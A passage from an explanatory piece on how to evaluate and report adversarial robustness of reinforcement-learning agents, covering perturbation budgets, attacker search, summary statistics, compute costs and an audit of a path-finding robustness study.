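Published comparisons often use the same budget for training and testing, and Andam and colleagues did so for their defences. They also found that WocaR's original program used ε = 0.01 on every task to calculate the range of actions an attacker could cause, although the usual test budgets are 5 to 15 times as large. They removed that fixed value from their own version. An undefended agent has a training budget of zero, so it is no surprise that it often does best at ε = 0.

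Matching the two budgets is reasonable when the user knows how large the perturbations will be. Every method should then train at that budget. To support a claim of general robustness, researchers can train each method at several budgets and draw a curve for each. They also need to say whether a curve follows the same agents across all budgets or uses new agents trained for each one. The first kind shows what happens if the attacker is stronger than expected, while the second shows how well the method can do when the user knows the budget beforehand. Andam and colleagues don't state which kind their sweep is.

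### Retrained attackers and rising curves

Learned attackers also need new training at each ε. Some attacker networks output a number between −1 and 1 for each reading, which the program multiplies by ε, so an attacker trained at 0.15 can be run at 0.05 by changing the multiplier. But training optimized its perturbations for their effect at 0.15. It may have learned to perturb the readings only in a posture where an error of 0.15 makes the robot fall, and an error of 0.05 in that posture may do nothing. Another attacker might cause a fall at 0.05 by disturbing the robot's rhythm over many steps. The rescaled attacker would then make the agent look more robust at 0.05 than it is.

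Increasing the budget has a built-in check. Any attack rule that stays within 0.05 also stays within 0.15, so the permitted sets are nested:

$$\varepsilon_1 \le \varepsilon_2 \;\Rightarrow\; N_{\varepsilon_1} \subseteq N_{\varepsilon_2} \;\Rightarrow\; J^*(\varepsilon_2) \le J^*(\varepsilon_1)$$

For a fixed agent, the true curve therefore cannot rise. If the measured curve rises by more than chance would explain, the search at the larger budget missed an attacker that the experimenter had already found at the smaller one. Experimenters can correct this without running more experiments by replacing each score with the lowest score at that budget or any smaller one. The corrected curve is a valid upper bound on the true one, but the rise is still a sign that the search was weak.

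The check also applies at ε = 0, because an attacker can always do nothing. On Walker2d, one of Zhang and colleagues' SA-PPO agents had an average return of 4,912 without an attack and 5,019 under the critic attack. With 50 episodes in each condition, the increase is about 3.8 standard errors. The critic attack evidently failed on this agent, since the Robust Sarsa attack cut its return to 2,606.

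A curve of scores against budget can also rise if experimenters train a new agent for each budget, because the agent at the larger budget may simply be better. It can also rise if each perturbation must have length exactly η, as in the attacks of Schott and colleagues, because a larger budget then excludes the smaller perturbations. An agent trained at one constant η never encountered a smaller perturbation, so it may do worse at half that size. Its score at η would then overstate its worst-case return against an attacker who may use any length up to η. Taking the lowest score across lengths up to η would correct part of the error.

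### Ways to summarise a curve

The safest way to report a sweep is to plot the whole curve with a band over training runs, but an average curve can still hide sudden failures in individual agents. Suppose each agent trained with a method gets a return of 3,000 up to its own breaking point and 500 beyond it, with breaking points spread evenly from ε = 0.05 to 0.15. The average curve then slopes down gently and passes through 1,750 at ε = 0.1, although no agent ever gets that return. Adding a thin line for each agent would show the sudden drops. The report should also state whether a 95% band covers each point separately or the whole curve, because a band for the whole curve has to be wider.

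Single numbers are easier to compare than full curves, but they give researchers more choice in how to summarize the results. The table shows several summaries of the Hopper curves for SA-Reg and Advis, using linear interpolation between the measured points.

| Summary | SA-Reg | Advis |
|---|---|---|
| Average return for ε from 0 to 0.05 | 2,460 | 2,303 |
| Average return for ε from 0 to 0.1 | 1,877 | 1,945 |
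| Average return for ε from 0.05 to 0.1 | 1,293 | 1,587 |
| Largest ε that keeps a return of 3,000 | 0.013 | None |
| Largest ε that keeps a return of 2,000 | 0.036 | 0.050 |
| Largest ε that keeps half the natural return | 0.041 | 0.091 |

The first three rows show the area under the curve divided by the width of the range, which is the expected return against an attacker whose budget is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. SA-Reg does best over the smallest budgets and Advis does best over the other two ranges, so a paper that reports an area has to justify its range.

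The area under a curve also doesn't show how few points were measured. On Walker2d, for ε from 0 to 0.1, SA-Reg's average return is 1,949 and RADIAL's is 1,177, although RADIAL does better at both 0.075 and 0.1. About 89% of SA-Reg's area lies between 0 and 0.05, where there are no intermediate measurements. If SA-Reg's return collapses at ε = 0.01, most of that area is an interpolation error.

The largest ε that keeps a required return is the most useful summary for someone with a definite requirement. It doesn't show whether an agent's return declines slowly or collapses beyond that point. When the curve is flat, a small change in the required return can also change the result substantially. SA-Reg's scores on Hopper are almost equal at 0.05 and 0.075, so lowering the required return from 1,370 to 1,360 raises the largest ε from 0.050 to 0.075. Stating the requirement as a share of natural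 return sets a lower standard for agents that perform badly without an attack. Advis's result in the last row is more than double SA-Reg's partly because Advis needs a return of only 1,300, while SA-Reg needs 1,778.

Unlike all these summaries, certified bounds hold for every attack within ε, including untried ones. Zhang and colleagues reported an action certification rate for Atari agents, the share of actions in the tested episodes proven not to change under any permitted perturbation. A rate of 100% proves that the agent is robust in those episodes, but a low rate is hard to interpret. On Pong, the rate was zero both for the undefended agent, which lost every game under attack, and for one defended agent, which won every game.

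A robustness proof may fail because the agent is fragile or because the bound is loose. When Andam and colleagues used computed bounds to train SA-Reg, the bound on the change in the agent's actions was far larger than the change that a ten-step search found. Another search method came closer to the bound in one step, so a weak search explains part of the gap. Bounds also tend to loosen as ε grows, so a certified curve may drop to zero at a much smaller ε than the one at which the agent fails.

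A certification rate below 100% also doesn't show how much return an agent could lose. In 2021, Fan Wu and colleagues introduced CROP, which can calculate lower bounds on the return for policies smoothed with random noise. The agent's true worst-case return at each ε then lies between this lower bound and its score under the strongest attack tried. If one agent's lower bound is above another's score under attack at some ε, the first agent is more robust at that budget, and only sampling error, not a new attack, could overturn the ranking.

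### Picking ε after seeing the results

A sweep over budgets gives authors several chances to find one at which their method looks good. Suppose two methods are equally robust and a researcher tests the difference at five budgets, each at the 5% level. If the five results were independent, at least one would be significant in 23% of experiments. If the measured gaps between the methods were normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.8 between every pair of budgets, this would fall to about 13%.

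Choosing the best budget also inflates the reported gain. In the same example, the largest of the five gaps averages about half a standard error above zero. With ten training runs per method and a between-run standard deviation of 800, the reported gain would average about 186 points even if the method had no advantage.

The usual corrections for multiple tests address this problem if the authors report how many budgets they tried. They don't help when a paper reports only the chosen budget, because readers can't tell whether it was fixed in advance. Authors who name the main ε before the experiment avoid this selection and can still publish the rest of the curve. Real crossings are still worth reporting. If a method leads only between 0.03 and 0.1, a user who expects perturbations in that range can rely on it, provided that new training runs show the lead in the same range.

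## What should a robustness paper report, and what does it cost?

A paper that compares robust training methods should report nine things:

1. The number of training runs per method, with each run's attacked return. Readers can then calculate the summary they need, such as the worst run if they plan to train only one agent.
2. What each interval or "±" covers, because the spread among one agent's episodes gives no information about a new training run.
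3. The settings tried for each method, with separate seeds for tuning and for the reported runs. Otherwise the winning setting's luck stays in its score.
4. The attacker search, including the range of settings, the number of attackers and the length of their training. A high return may only mean that the search was weak.
5. The strongest attacker's score on fresh episodes, because the lowest of many averages is partly luck.
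6. The full definition of ε: the norm, the scaling constants, any clipping, the readings the attacker may change, how often it may act, and the budget used in training. Another team can't rebuild the attack from the number alone.
7. A robustness curve with attackers retrained at each budget, because a lead may exist only near one value of ε.
8. Natural return, because an agent that never learned the task may have nothing to lose under attack.
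9. The main comparison, fixed before the final runs. With enough methods, tasks and budgets, some comparison will look good by chance.

A second 2026 paper by the team behind Advis, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), shows why tuning and reporting need separate seeds. Two of the RaC ("robustness as a constraint") methods it proposes, RaC-SA and RaC-Radial, adjust the weight of the robustness penalty during training to keep the estimated loss under attack below a tolerated share of the return. On HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial's return under the Robust Sarsa attack was 888 with a tolerance of 10%, 4,680 with 20% and 3,769 with 50%. The main results table gives the best of the three scores for each method on each of the three tasks, so the same scores apparently served for both tuning and reporting. With a tolerance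 of 20% on every task, RaC-SA would have scored 4,435 on HalfCheetah instead of 4,802.

The same paper shows how much a conclusion can depend on which methods are compared. Andam and colleagues conclude that the RaC family is the most robust on every task, but their eight methods don't include Advis. On Hopper, Advis had a best-attack score of 1,569 in its own paper, with the same budget and attacker grid, while the best RaC method scored 1,487.

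### Checklists and software

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist with their papers. It covers error bars and the source of variation behind them, the choice of hyperparameters, and the compute used, including compute for experiments left out of the paper. Authors may answer "no" if they explain why. An earlier reproducibility checklist by Joelle Pineau and colleagues also includes the exact number of training and evaluation runs. As general machine-learning checklists, they don't cover the strength of an attacker search, testing the chosen attacker on fresh episodes, or the definition of ε, so an author could complete both and still publish a score that depends on a weak attack.

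Software can record some of the missing details. With the Advis paper, Andam and colleagues released advrl, a library of the main defences and the three learned attacks, Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD. It saves each agent's normalisation statistics, which another team needs to convert ε into physical units. It also saves the command that started each training run, the seeds of each attack test and the return of every test episode. The library doesn't yet tune attackers automatically. Its summary file combines the test episodes of only one agent, so researchers still have to combine results across training runs.

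The *RoAd-RL* library (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) automates sweeps over perturbation budgets and calculates CVaR and the area under the robustness curve. Its documented example loads one trained agent for LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft-landing task, and attacks it at budgets of 0, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05 with three seeds. These seeds only determine the test episodes, so an author who reported "three seeds" from this example would have tested only one training run.

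The library's attacks are PGD, its one-step relative the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and an attack that changes only a few influential readings. It has no learned attackers. For agents with discrete actions, ε limits the change to each reading, but for agents with continuous actions it limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. LunarLander has eight readings, so at the same ε a discrete-action agent can face a perturbation √8, or about 2.8, times as long.

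Mohan and colleagues used the library to run 115,200 test episodes, but on only six trained agents. They reported the ratio of each area under the curve to the agent's score without an attack or defence. For the PPO agent on LunarLander, this ratio was between 1.28 and 1.47 under the three attacks, as if the attacks had helped it. Mohan and colleagues warn that this isn't real robustness, because the agent had barely learned the task. Its best average return in training was 122.5, compared with 273.4 for the DQN agent. On a driving task, another PPO agent had a ratio of exactly 1.000 in all 21 listed combinations of attack and defence, as it would if it always chose the same action. Readers can't recognise such cases from the ratio alone.

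### What the experiments cost

Attacking an agent thoroughly can take hundreds of times as much compute as training it. The RaC paper, by Andam and colleagues, reports the compute used in the full attacker search for one method on one task. The last column shows their totals divided by the number of attackers.

| Attack | Attackers | CPU-hours | CPU-minutes per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Sarsa | 432 | 172 | 24 |
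| SA-RL | 600 | 275 | 28 |
| PA-AD | 1,296 | 935 | 43 |
| Total | 2,328 | 1,382 | 36 |

At 1,382 CPU-hours per method per task, eight methods take 11,056 CPU-hours on one task and 33,168 on three. The Advis paper lists about 8,292 CPU-hours for six methods on one task, the same amount per method. These totals exclude training the agents and the extra attacks used to select them.

The 1,382 CPU-hours almost certainly cover a single agent. Both papers mention three training seeds, but learned attackers have to train separately against each agent, and the Advis paper reports 2,328 attackers per agent. For the RaC paper, Andam and colleagues tested several agents from each method's hyperparameter search and reported the one that did best under attack. If the 1,382 CPU-hours are for one agent, the 33,168 CPU-hours covered 24 agents, one for each combination of method and task.

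Testing ten agents at five budgets would take

$$10 \times 5 \times 1{,}382 = 69{,}100 \text{ CPU-hours}$$

for each method and task, or 55,280 if one of the budgets is zero and needs no attackers. Comparing two methods on one task at five non-zero budgets would keep a 64-core machine busy for 90 days. Six methods on three tasks would take more than two years.

Even these estimates may be low. An SA-RL attacker supposedly takes 28 CPU-minutes to train with PPO for 2 million steps and then play 1,000 test episodes, but the Advis paper lists 71 minutes for training an ordinary PPO agent for as many steps. The attackers may have trained with faster settings, or the totals may count only one of the three seeds used for each attacker setting, in which case the true compute time would be three times as high.

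Training ten agents takes much less compute than running a separate attacker search for each one. An SA-Reg agent trains in about 2.2 hours, so ten take about 22 hours of running time (somewhat more in CPU-hours if training uses several cores).

### Spending a fixed allowance

Suppose a team has 1,382 CPU-hours per method on one task, enough for one full search. The table shows how the team could instead test ten agents at four non-zero perturbation budgets. It uses the average times above and counts an hour of training as one CPU-hour.

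| Step | CPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Train ten agents to report and one extra agent for choosing attacker settings | 24 |
| Attack the extra agent at the main budget with all 776 settings, one seed each | 461 |
| Attack each of the ten agents with 30 of the strongest settings, ten per attack, at four budgets | 631 |
| Run the strongest attacker for each agent and budget on 1,000 fresh episodes | about 5 |
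| Attack each of the ten agents with about 44 more settings at the main budget | 261 |

The attackers use the same settings, but each one trains against the agent it will attack. The results exclude the extra agent's score because that agent faced a much larger search than the others.

The strongest attack settings differ between defences, so each method needs its own search on an extra agent. They may also differ between runs of one defence, so sharing them across runs is risky. The last step in the table can check for this if the team draws the 44 settings at random from the full grid. If random settings often do more damage than the shared ones, the shared settings are a poor fit and the scores at the other budgets are probably too high.

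Researchers can save more compute by starting with attacks that need little of it. Andam and colleagues screened agents for the RaC paper by testing each one against 40 Robust Sarsa attackers, which takes about 16 CPU-hours per agent. Random noise and MAD need no attacker training. If an agent collapses under one of these attacks, it needs no further search, because a stronger attacker could hardly lower its score. But that score has to stay in the results. Andam and colleagues discarded the agents that did badly, which makes sense for finding one good agent but hides how often the method fails.

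A team can also run fewer test episodes during the search. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, so 1,000 of them take up to 1 million simulated steps, compared with 2 million for training an SA-RL or PA-AD attacker. Up to a third of the simulation therefore goes into measuring attackers precisely, and most are too weak to matter. Testing each attacker for 50 episodes, and only the strongest for 1,000, would free compute for more agents.

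Using fewer tasks saves the most compute. The 33,168 CPU-hours spent on eight methods and three tasks would cover a full search against 12 agents from each of two methods on one task. If the between-run standard deviation is 800 points, that experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 900 points. The result would apply to only one task, but it would compare the methods rather than single agents.

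Teams can reuse each other's work too. The RaC and Advis papers report the same scores for SA-Reg, RADIAL and WocaR, so Andam and colleagues probably ran those searches only once. If researchers publish all their trained agents and attackers, others can compare a new method with them without rerunning the baselines. They should still test the old agents against any new kind of attack.

### Small groups and narrower claims

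One objection is that if reviewers insist on ten agents, five perturbation budgets and thousands of attackers, only well-funded laboratories will be able to publish on robustness, and good ideas from small research groups may go unpublished. At an assumed price of 4 US cents per CPU-hour, the full design would cost about $2,800 per method and task, or about $50,000 for six methods on three tasks.

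However, most of the nine items need little or no extra compute. Any group can report every score, explain what its "±" means, define ε and name its main comparison in advance. The training runs, the attacker search and the robustness curve need much more compute, and a group that doesn't have it can make a narrower claim. For example, showing that a published agent fails requires only that agent and one successful attacker.

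| Claim | Design that can support it |
|---|---|
| This agent can fail at this budget | One agent and one damaging attacker, scored on fresh episodes |
| This agent withstood the attacks tried | One agent, a wide search and a full list of attacker settings |
| Agent A is more robust than agent B | Both agents, with equal search effort against each |
| Method A beats method B by a large margin | About five to ten new training runs per method, with every agent attacked |
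| Method A beats method B by a small margin | As many runs as the expected gain requires, often dozens or hundreds |
| Method A beats method B over a range of budgets | Enough runs for the expected gain, with new attackers at each budget |
| Most agents trained with this method will be robust | At least 20 runs, with the worst score reported |

A stronger attack could overturn any of these claims except the first.

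Narrower claims help small groups only if reviewers accept them. If reviewers reject papers for testing only one task, authors have a reason to spread the same compute over three tasks, with too few agents on each to compare the methods.

### Auditing a path-finding study

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) trains a neural network to guide four simulated robots to their goals on an 8×8 grid. The robots share the network, but each sees only the 5×5 area around itself. The score is the fraction of robots that reach their goals within 64 steps.

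The study compares ordinary PPO with two defences. Adv-PPO trains on attacked observations and penalises changes in the robots' actions. Adv-PPO+MACER continues that training with an extra term that encourages the network to keep its preferred action when random noise alters the observation. Each score in the table comes from 30 episodes per attack setting.

| Method | Training runs | No attack | Average of 21 attack settings | Worst setting |
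|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% |
| Adv-PPO | 1 | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% |
| Adv-PPO+MACER | 3 | 95.0% ± 0.8 | 94.8% ± 0.3 | 77.5% ± 6.0 |

Ahmed does well on several of the nine items. The paper reports success rates without an attack, plots success against the perturbation budget and gives the attacked scores of all three Adv-PPO+MACER runs. Training, checkpoint selection and final testing use separate sets of maps. The definition of ε is also unusually complete. At every step, the attacker may change each of the network's 75 inputs by at most ε, and the changed values must stay between 0 and 1.

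The weakest part of the design is the number of training runs. The Adv-PPO network started from the PPO network, and all three Adv-PPO+MACER runs started from one Adv-PPO network. The three seeds therefore vary only the last 50,000 steps of training, and the "±" doesn't show how much the results would vary if someone repeated the whole process. Ahmed states that the earlier stages used one seed and promises to discuss the implication, but the limitations section covers only the size of the task and the strength of the attacks.

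The ± 6.0 may not reflect real differences among the three networks. Thirty episodes with four robots give 120 outcomes. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 3.8 points if the robots succeeded independently, and 7.6 if all four always succeeded or failed together. Using the same maps for every network removes some of this variation.

The gain from Adv-PPO is convincing for the two networks tested. In the worst setting for each, 71 of 120 robots reached their goals with Adv-PPO and 3 with PPO. A gap that large makes it plausible that Adv-PPO would help again in new training runs, but one run per method isn't enough to tell how reliably.

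The three additional runs support the smaller claim that further training made this particular Adv-PPO network more robust. All three scored higher than the network they started from, both on average and in the worst setting. Ahmed attributes the gain to the MACER term, but the further training also used more attacked observations, a lower learning rate and a stronger incentive to explore. Isolating the MACER term's effect would require a control run with the other changes but without that term.

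Ahmed also reports that Adv-PPO+MACER raises average success under attack by 2.4 points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 4.9. The interval comes from resampling the 21 attack settings, so it reflects variation between settings but not between training runs. One setting accounts for more than a third of the gain, although Ahmed writes that no single setting drives it. Adv-PPO scored 59.2% in that setting, and the three later networks must have averaged at least 77.5%, because none can score below its own worst result. The setting therefore contributes at least 0.87 of the 2.4 points, and the other 20 gain 1.6 points or less on average.

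The claim that robustness barely reduces performance without an attack is also uncertain. PPO and Adv-PPO differ by one robot in 120, and that sample is too small to rule out a loss of several percentage points.

To check the strength of the attacks, Ahmed ran PGD from five random starting points and reported the lowest success rate, which was 72.5% for the PPO network at ε = 0.20. But according to the paper's introduction, the one-step FGSM attack cut the same network's success rate to 2.5% at that budget. PGD can use any perturbation that FGSM can, so it missed far more damaging attacks even from five starting points. The study also didn't include a learned attacker.

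At ε = 0.20, the two defences also differ by only four robots out of 120 in the PGD test. Adv-PPO+MACER's advantage over PPO at this budget is 10 points, while the restarts lowered scores by 3 to 8 points, although Ahmed describes the advantage as ten times larger than the effect of the restarts.

The perturbation budget is hard to connect to real sensor errors. Each input is 0 or 1, for example to show whether a cell contains an obstacle. Ahmed motivates the study with sensors that report obstacles that aren't there, but a false obstacle changes an input by 1, and the PGD test allows at most 0.30. Rounding each input to the nearest whole number would undo every perturbation below 0.5, so the undefended PPO network with rounded inputs would keep its full 95.8% against FGSM and PGD at ε = 0.20 or 0.30. Ahmed deliberately excludes such preprocessing, and it wouldn't help against an attacker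 who altered the inputs after the rounding, or in the study's noise tests that flip whole cells.
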